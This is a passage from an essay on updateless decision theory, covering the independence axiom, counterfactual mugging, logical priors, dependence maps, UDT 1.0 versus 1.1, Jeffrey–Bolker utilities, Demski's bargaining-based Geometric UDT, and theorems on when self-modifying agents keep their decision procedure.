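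Like Machina's agent, this one lets an option that is no longer available affect what she does now. Her preferences needn't change, but her behaviour depends on her history. Thornley and Hendrycks add that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms, including independence, all assume completeness. An updateless agent can therefore resist the usual defence of independence in two separate ways, by being updateless or by having incomplete preferences.

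### Reasons that don't depend on updating

Even if the money pump fails, an updateless agent might have other reasons to maximise expected utility. Several came up in the discussion that followed a 2026 essay, which argued that decision theorists should give up expected utility altogether. The essay compared independence to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before discovering consistent geometries without it.

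The best reason for an updateless agent to maximise expected utility comes from a 2012 argument by Benja Fallenstein. In it, a genie chooses a complete plan for you, specifying what to do in every conceivable situation. An outcome, for the genie, includes everything about the world that matters to you. Fallenstein says that if one result of an experiment would make a plan look better to you, and the other would make it look no worse, you should already think better of the plan, just as you should already be more confident of a theory if you expect the evidence to favour it. This principle is very close to the independence axiom, and the genie chooses whole policies, as an updateless agent does.

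The essay accepts that the argument works for the genie but denies that real agents, who live through time, resemble the genie. An updateless agent can't give that reply, because it does resemble the genie. A better answer is that the argument assumes you can work out how good a plan is by judging it after each result and combining the verdicts. Alice and Bob deny this, because they judge their plan by how it treats each of them across all the possibilities. Fallenstein would say that if fairness matters, it belongs in the description of the outcome. It can always be put there, but for this couple that again makes the value of Atlanta depend on the odds of a job in California.

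The essay objects, much as Buchak did, that such additions can excuse any behaviour. A commenter tried to rule out one such addition with a version of Allais's problem in which the money goes to a charity and the agent never learns the result. She then can't be disappointed at having missed a sure thing, so if she still has Allais's preferences, they are harder to explain by adding a feeling to the outcome.

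Stuart Armstrong gave a different reason to use averages in 2009. He argued that even agents who reject the independence axiom should come close to maximising expected utility when they face many separate gambles. Suppose each gamble wins $3 or loses $1 with equal probability. One gamble has an average of $1 and a standard deviation of $2, while ten thousand together have an average of $10,000 and a standard deviation of only $200. An agent who judges the total therefore has little to consider except the average, whatever her attitude to risk. The argument fits an updateless agent particularly well because she chooses a policy for all her gambles at once.

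The essay replies that the result fails when gains and losses compound. Suppose each round multiplies your wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. On average, your wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical run has equal numbers of wins and losses, and each win-loss pair multiplies your wealth by 0.9. After 100 rounds, the average is about 130 times your starting wealth, while the typical result is about half a percent of it. The essay recommends maximising the long-run growth rate instead, an approach known as ergodicity economics. It counts this as a violation of independence because the right way to evaluate a bet depends on how wealth accumulates.

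Commenters doubted that it is one. An agent who maximises growth in such games is maximising the expected logarithm of her final wealth, which is an ordinary utility function. If gains are added instead of compounded, she bets differently, but her preferences over final wealth stay the same. The essay wrongly treats a change in the best policy as a change in the utility function, as the observer at the cash machine did. Another commenter noted that sticking to a plan proves nothing either way, since agents who obey independence also stick to their plans.

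The same distinction came up for updateless decision theory. One reply was that an updateless agent only appears to violate independence, because it still has a numerical utility function when it chooses a policy. This is right about the theory as its proponents formulate it, and about every predictor problem in which the agent cares only about money, but it doesn't answer Garrabrant's question of why the agent should use such a function to rank policies.

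Dai, who also replied to the essay, said his doubts about independence had helped lead him to updateless decision theory two months after he posted about them. In his write-up of the theory, he still used expected utility to deal with uncertainty about mathematics, but called this "a temporary placeholder until that problem is solved". As far as he knows, nobody has solved it.

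## What the description must contain besides the utility function

Suppose that an updateless agent does maximise expected utility, whatever her reasons, and that her utility function is short and context-free. To regenerate her policy, we also need her prior, a map of what depends on her algorithm's output, and the procedure that selects a policy. The inequality for the walker with twenty instruments therefore gains a term:

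K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(P) + K(G) + K(M) + c

P is now her prior instead of her updated beliefs, G is the dependence map, and M is the selection procedure. As before, K is description length, and c is the small extra length needed to join the parts.

### The prior

Philosophers often describe a decision problem by giving someone's beliefs, desires and available actions at the moment of choice. In *Coherent Care* (2026), Demski calls this a decision-point and defines a decision problem as a function, possibly involving chance, that takes a decision procedure as input and returns a record of what happens. The function can query what the procedure would do at one or more decision-points but has no access to its source code. In Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, for example, the function queries what the procedure would do on seeing a full box, then fills the box or leaves it empty depending on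 the answer.

With this definition, Demski can check whether a problem gives the agent accurate beliefs. In the smoking problem, causal agents always smoke, so smoking is no evidence that a causal agent has the gene. A causal agent who knows how she decides can't believe that the statistics about smokers apply to her. Demski calls a problem observation-calibrated if the agent's probabilities at each decision-point match the true ones, given what she observes there. The condition doesn't apply to observations that never actually occur, so a predictor may imagine the agent seeing a full box that she will never see. The transparent boxes meet this condition, and updateless agents earn more from them on average than causal agents do.

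A stricter test would require that every agent the predictor imagines must know she may be imaginary. This suits agents who update, such as the causal agent who suspects she is in a simulation. Demski prefers the first test because it seems more general, though he could imagine concluding that the two are equally expressive.

He also concedes that no single updateless procedure is optimal for all observation-calibrated problems, although each problem has some updateless procedure that is optimal for it. The problem specifies only the agent's beliefs at the decision-point, so the prior has to be part of the procedure.

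Counterfactual mugging shows why this matters. The agent wants only money, and the predictor is asking her for $50, so she knows that the coin landed on the losing side. Let q be her prior probability for the side that would have won her $1,000,000. With a perfect predictor, a policy of paying is worth

1,000,000q − 50(1 − q).

A policy of paying has positive expected value when q, the prior probability of winning the toss, is above 50/1,000,050, or about 0.00005. The agent should therefore pay if the coin is fair, but if q is 0.00001, the policy loses about $40 on average. In both cases, she is certain when she decides that she lost the toss. If nothing else in her updated beliefs records the original odds, the two decision-points are identical. A rule that uses only those beliefs must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets one wrong. Causal and evidential agents don't need the prior,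 because they refuse both times.

For a single coin, we need only one bit to say which side of the threshold q is on. A prior over everything could take far more bits, but it can also be short. Demski notes that specifying the prior adds little to the description's length for agents that already come with one, such as AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives more weight to environments with shorter programs.

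### A coin made of mathematics

The predictor could use a digit of pi instead of a coin. Suppose he asks for $50 if the millionth digit is even, and pays $1,000,000 if it is odd and he predicts that the agent would have paid. An agent whose prior gives each possibility a probability of 1/2 pays, by the same calculation as before. Now suppose the digit is even and her prior already includes that fact. Her utilities and the stakes are the same, but she refuses, because q is zero and paying can only lose her $50.

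*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for keeping the ignorant prior. An AI has to write a program that will face this problem, with stakes of $100 and $10,000, and the AI will receive the winnings. The AI can't calculate the digit, but the program can. For the AI, deciding whether the program should pay amounts to deciding whether to bet on the digit, winning $10,000 if it is odd and losing $100 if it is even. The AI takes the bet, so it writes a program that pays even if the digit is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

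*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that the program should inherit a "logical prior" from its less capable creator. The program would then pay the mugger, but it would still calculate the digit if offered an ordinary bet on it. The proposal relies on counterpossibles, since the predictor may have to consider what the program would do if it had verified something false.

A prior has to specify which mathematical facts the agent is uncertain about. This needn't take many bits. We could stop the agent's calculations after a fixed number of steps, and any limit up to a trillion takes about 40 bits to write down. Choosing the limit is harder, and the utility function doesn't determine it.

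If we stop the agent's thinking very early, its beliefs may be useless. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) discusses this problem for logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves those probabilities as the agent thinks. The early probabilities can be almost anything, so there is little reason to honour commitments the agent would have made based on them.

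They would like an agent to use what it learns later wherever that is an advantage. Their example is an ordinary coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. The agent sees some demonstration flips, and then the predictor makes the flip that counts. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, he may give the agent $100, depending on what it would have done on heads.

In one version, he considers what she would have done after the demonstration she actually saw. She should then pay if the probability of heads is below 10/11. For a coin like this, the probability of another head after n heads in a row is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so she pays after eight heads in a row and refuses after ten.

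In another version, he gives her the $100 with a probability equal to her overall chance of paying, across all the demonstrations she might have seen. She should then always pay. Tails has a probability of 1/2 when averaged over the possible biases, so being willing to pay after any given demonstration adds an expected $50 and costs at most $10, both weighted by the probability of that demonstration.

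An updateless agent thus acts as if she had updated on the demonstration when the predictor updates on it, and ignores it when he doesn't. Demski and colleagues want something similar for mathematical knowledge, but it isn't clear what counts as an observation when an agent learns by thinking. They propose treating the agent's complete list of beliefs as the observation, so that a policy gives an action for every possible state of belief. Written out, such a policy would be far longer than one for instrument readings.

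### The dependence map

The two versions of the biased coin have the same utilities and the same prior. They differ only in which of the agent's outputs the predictor responds to, and this information belongs in G.

Yudkowsky and Soares first define a version of FDT without a map. Its "true" operator takes a mathematical statement and revises the agent's probabilities as if that statement held. For example, it would give the probability of the Riemann hypothesis if the twin prime conjecture were false (both are famous unsolved problems about prime numbers). An agent could apply it to "my function returns a" for each action a. Since it isn't clear how to define such an operator, they instead use Pearl's operator, which requires somebody to supply the map G.

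Functional decision theory's formula is short because it takes the hardest part of the theory, a map of logical dependencies, as an input. Finding that map is therefore perhaps the theory's largest open problem, and its proponents don't know whether Pearl's framework allows a satisfactory solution. Some hope to do without the map by conditioning on mathematical statements, but they would first have to define probabilities conditional on false ones.

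How much G adds to the description depends on whether a general method could work out the arrows from the agent's other beliefs. If so, the description would need only that method, however many copies and predictors she met. Otherwise, somebody has to specify the arrows by hand. If she interacts with 1,000 other programs, an arbitrary list of which ones depend on her output takes up to 1,000 bits. The rule "every program with the same code as mine" is much shorter, but it misses a predictor who has only a rough model of her.

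In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Wei Dai asks how people should reason about the correlation between their own decisions and those of others. Updateless decision theory (UDT) assumes that an agent has its own source code and inputs as strings of symbols, so it can treat this correlation as a well-defined mathematical problem. People have no such access to themselves, and Dai isn't sure the theory is on the right track.

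### The selection procedure

"Choose the best policy" is a short instruction, but agents can carry it out in different ways. Dai's theory, like FDT, has two versions. The earlier one, now called UDT 1.0, chooses a single response, and the later one, UDT 1.1, chooses the whole policy.

Demski and colleagues describe a case in which UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1 can choose differently. An agent presses a red or a green button, forgets which it pressed, and then chooses again, knowing that this is its second try. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. Suppose its prior assigns probability r to pressing red on the other try. Red then has an expected value of 5r and green 10(1 − r), so a UDT 1.0 agent presses red if r is above 2/3. If r is above 2/3 on both tries, it presses red twice and gets $5. A UDT 1.1 agent compares whole policies, so it presses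 green twice and gets $10.

Specifying the version takes very few bits, but running UDT 1.1 may be impossible. For the walker's twenty instruments, it would have to compare 2^1,048,576 policies. Running time doesn't count toward description length, so the description can be short even though nobody could use it to find the policy by brute force. Demski and colleagues consider it unrealistic to build a powerful agent that settles every response in a single computation. A real agent has to do some new thinking in new situations.

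### What the utility function is about

The walker's utility function is short partly because we took the meanings of "wet" and "dry" for granted. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski criticises a view he calls reductive utility, which holds that each possible world is a complete physical configuration of the universe and that a computable function must assign every world a utility. If the agent cares about beauty or consciousness, the function has to detect them in an arrangement of particles. On this view, the walker's function would have to define wet clothes in terms of quarks. It would then be longer than three numbers, though it might still be much shorter than the policy.

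Requiring the function to be computable also excludes some preferences that are easy to state. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. We can represent a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that reads the string can return 10 when it finds a 1, but it can never return −10 for a string of all zeros, because a 1 might still come later. One sentence defines this utility function, but no program computes it, so it has no description length if that means the length of the shortest program that computes it.

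A defender of reductive utility could welcome this result, because it disallows the preferences behind a paradox in which an agent always puts off pressing the button until tomorrow. Demski prefers to keep such preferences and give up the function over worlds. He draws on the work of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, whose axioms assign probabilities and values directly to events, such as "it rains tomorrow". Their theory doesn't need complete worlds, and the agent only has to be consistent about how events combine. If A and B can't both happen, then

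V(A or B) = [ P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B) ] / [ P(A) + P(B) ]

where P is the probability of an event and V is its value.

The agent with the button can now calculate its expected utility at any point without evaluating an endless history. Suppose it assigns probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on the first day, 1/8 to the second, and so on. At the start, its expected utility is 0. After one day without pressing, the probability that it will ever press is 1/3, and its expected utility is about −3.3. After two days, these figures are 1/5 and −6. Pressing the button guarantees a utility of 10, so the agent presses it immediately.

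This solution makes it harder to separate the utility function from the prior. The value of "I haven't pressed the button yet" fell from −3.3 to −6 because the agent's probabilities changed, even though it still wanted the same thing. A list of event values therefore partly encodes the agent's beliefs, and we can't count K(U) and K(P) separately without first working out an underlying utility function.

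In a review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Kosoy agrees that defining preferences in terms of fundamental physics is a problem, since the agent's understanding of physics may change. But she thinks the Jeffrey–Bolker approach offers only a hint of a solution, because Demski doesn't say what language the events are expressed in or how observations change their values. She points to another framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps the utility function and changes how the agent averages over possibilities. She says this framework also has significant caveats.

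She is also sceptical that we need uncomputable utility functions, and shows that switching to events doesn't always make them manageable. Suppose someone picks a random computer program at the beginning of time, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. We can simulate any finite number of days. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no algorithm can compute. Demski's agent could calculate its expected utility only because its prior gave this event a computable probability.

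Demski later said he had set up a "false dichotomy for illustration". He had wanted to make separate points about beliefs, utilities and computability. A function over worlds doesn't have to be computable. His example still shows that a utility function can be short to state but impossible to compute. Kosoy's example shows that whether an agent can act on its utility function may depend on its prior.

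### Values that depend on who you are

A description of a physical world also leaves out which person in it is you. Suppose someone will copy you tonight, and one of you will wake in a red room and the other in a blue one. Whoever wakes in the red room can take $10 or send $100 to the person in the blue room. Tonight you are equally likely to wake in either room, so you would want the person in the red room to send the $100. But if you wake in the red room and care only about yourself, you will take the $10.

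Philosophers call values like these indexical, because they refer to "me", "here" or "now". Dai says they aren't reflectively consistent, because tonight you would want to change what you will want in the morning. UDT avoids the conflict because its utility function takes only the world's history as input and can't distinguish you from your copy. But people seem to have indexical values, and Dai doesn't know what to do about that.

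A utility function can easily express indexical values if it takes the person's location as a second input, as in "the money that goes to the person at location i". This adds very little length, but the same world would then have one value for you and another for your copy, so the function wouldn't be context-free if outcomes are whole worlds. The form of UDT's utility function therefore excludes indexical values, even though they can be compact.

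### An agent that is unsure what it values

An agent may also be uncertain about its own utility function. In *Geometric UDT* (2025), Demski imagines people building a superintelligent machine without knowing whether human values favour puppies or rainbows, each with probability 1/2. The machine will find out within seconds and can then fill the universe with either. A universe of rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, and a universe of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. Filling the universe with the one they don't value is worth 0.

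Finding out what people value and then producing it seems to be the best policy, at least when those values don't extend to other possible worlds. Under values that do, which Demski calls "nosy neighbours", puppies or rainbows count in the world that didn't happen as well as in the one that did. The table shows the expected utility of each policy for both kinds of values.

| Policy | Values that count only the actual world | Values that count both worlds |
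|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what they don't value | 0 | 95 |

With nosy values, an updateless machine always makes rainbows, even when it knows that people value puppies.

The value of a universe of rainbows depends on what the machine would have done elsewhere, so these values aren't context-free over ordinary outcomes. Demski makes them a function of a single world by adding facts about the alternatives to that world's description, much as Broome would. Demski thinks such facts are hard to exclude, since mathematics alone may contain a good enough description of the world that didn't happen.

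He proposes that the machine treat the two hypotheses about human values as parties to a negotiation. If the negotiation fails, the machine does what an agent that updates would do, which here means making whatever people value. Otherwise, it chooses the policy that maximises the product of the two hypotheses' gains over that fallback, a rule from the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. In this example, neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses, so the machine can do no better than the fallback.

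Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that each world is much better suited to making what its people don't value. The world where people value puppies could hold rainbows worth 300, and the world where they value rainbows could hold puppies worth 300. Under the fallback, the puppy hypothesis gets 90 and the rainbow hypothesis gets 100. If the machine makes rainbows in the first world and puppies in the second, each hypothesis gets 300, for gains of 210 and 200. That trade has the largest product of gains, so the machine makes it.

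Such a policy still maximises expected utility for some prior, which Demski calls the "fair" prior, but this may differ from the machine's actual beliefs, which he calls the "honest" prior. In the puppy example, raising the probability of the puppy hypothesis from 1/2 to 10/19 makes all four policies equally good. The fair prior then doesn't determine what the machine does, so the description must also specify the fallback.

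One commenter thought that always making rainbows was right, because if neither candidate utility function depends on which world is actual, the machine might as well make whatever is easier to produce. Demski accepts this if an even split is the best representation of what people want. But if people have definite values and don't know them, he thinks they should prefer a policy that is better by those values, whatever they are, to one that maximises their current estimate. The disagreement is about what the probabilities represent, so knowing both candidate utility functions doesn't settle it.

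The proposal has a serious limitation when two hypotheses imply exactly opposite preferences. Any gain for one is then a loss for the other, so the product of all the gains can't rise above zero unless some hypothesis loses. The machine therefore has no reason to choose a policy over the fallback, even one that would benefit all the other hypotheses. Demski expects such pairs to be common when machine learning generates the hypotheses.

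In reply to another comment, he says that probabilities in UDT can seem more like a "caring measure" of how much the agent cares about each possibility. This interpretation is hard to avoid because an updateless agent's ranking of policies depends only on probabilities multiplied by utilities. An agent who gives heads a probability of 1/2 will choose the same policy as one who gives it 1/5 but values everything four times as much on heads. We can rule out the second description only by insisting that a dollar is worth the same on heads as on tails. A context-free utility function is therefore part of what lets us tell an updateless agent's beliefs from its values.

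*Coherent Care* extends the negotiation to ordinary facts. Demski suggests that an agent may count the result of the mugger's coin toss among the facts that determine what it cares about. The agent's heads and tails versions then negotiate as separate parties. Their fallback is to refuse, since an agent who has updated on tails won't pay. Paying would leave the tails version $50 worse off than the fallback, so the agent refuses. If the agent doesn't divide the possibilities this way, it pays. Its prior and its utilities for money are the same in both cases, so a description of its policy must also include how it divides the possibilities. Demski says he hasn't fully worked this out.

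### Agents that trust their later choices

Demski wants the parts of an agent to share a purpose, so that they don't work against each other. Demski and colleagues study the related question of when an agent would not want to change how it will decide later. They say that a property "tiles" if an agent that has it isn't motivated to get rid of it.

In Demski and colleagues' model, some actions modify the agent's future responses. For example, a robot could resolder its own circuits. It could also only pretend to resolder them, and later behave exactly as the new circuits would have made it behave. The first theorem assumes that both policies have the same expected utility, because the world responds only to outward behaviour. A UDT 1.1 agent therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself, because a policy without modifications is always just as good. The proof is short, but Demski and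 colleagues find it unsatisfying because the agent chooses everything in a single decision, so there is no later decision for it to trust.

They therefore turn to UDT 1.0. The second theorem adds the assumption that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good individually. This excludes the trap with the red and green buttons. But assuming that the agent avoids such traps comes close to assuming the conclusion.

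The third theorem requires more reasoning from the agent, which knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 but not which actions it will take. It reaches the same conclusion from these assumptions:

- A self-modification changes the response to one other observation and can't force further modifications.
- It is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it and then giving the new response anyway.
- The agent expects its best response to one observation to remain best when it considers that response together with a good response to another.
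- For any two observations, the agent expects "whatever response a search would select" to do at least as well as the best specific response it can identify.

Demski and colleagues compare the last of these to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The proof also needs a probability distribution that assigns probabilities to statements about itself, which is hard to construct without contradiction.

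All three theorems use one probability distribution p and one utility function u throughout. The agent's earlier and later selves therefore share a purpose by assumption, and the theorems don't provide the principle of coherence that Nesov thought was missing. The theorems also hold for a u of any length, so even an agent whose utility function is a wrapper could satisfy them.

In *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), Demski describes a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, as an incremental improvement. Self-modifications are a separate class of actions and always work in the first paper, while in the second any action might disrupt the agent's computation. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims that the chess-move assumption can be weakened to let the agent misjudge its later choices at first, provided its average error approaches zero as it learns.
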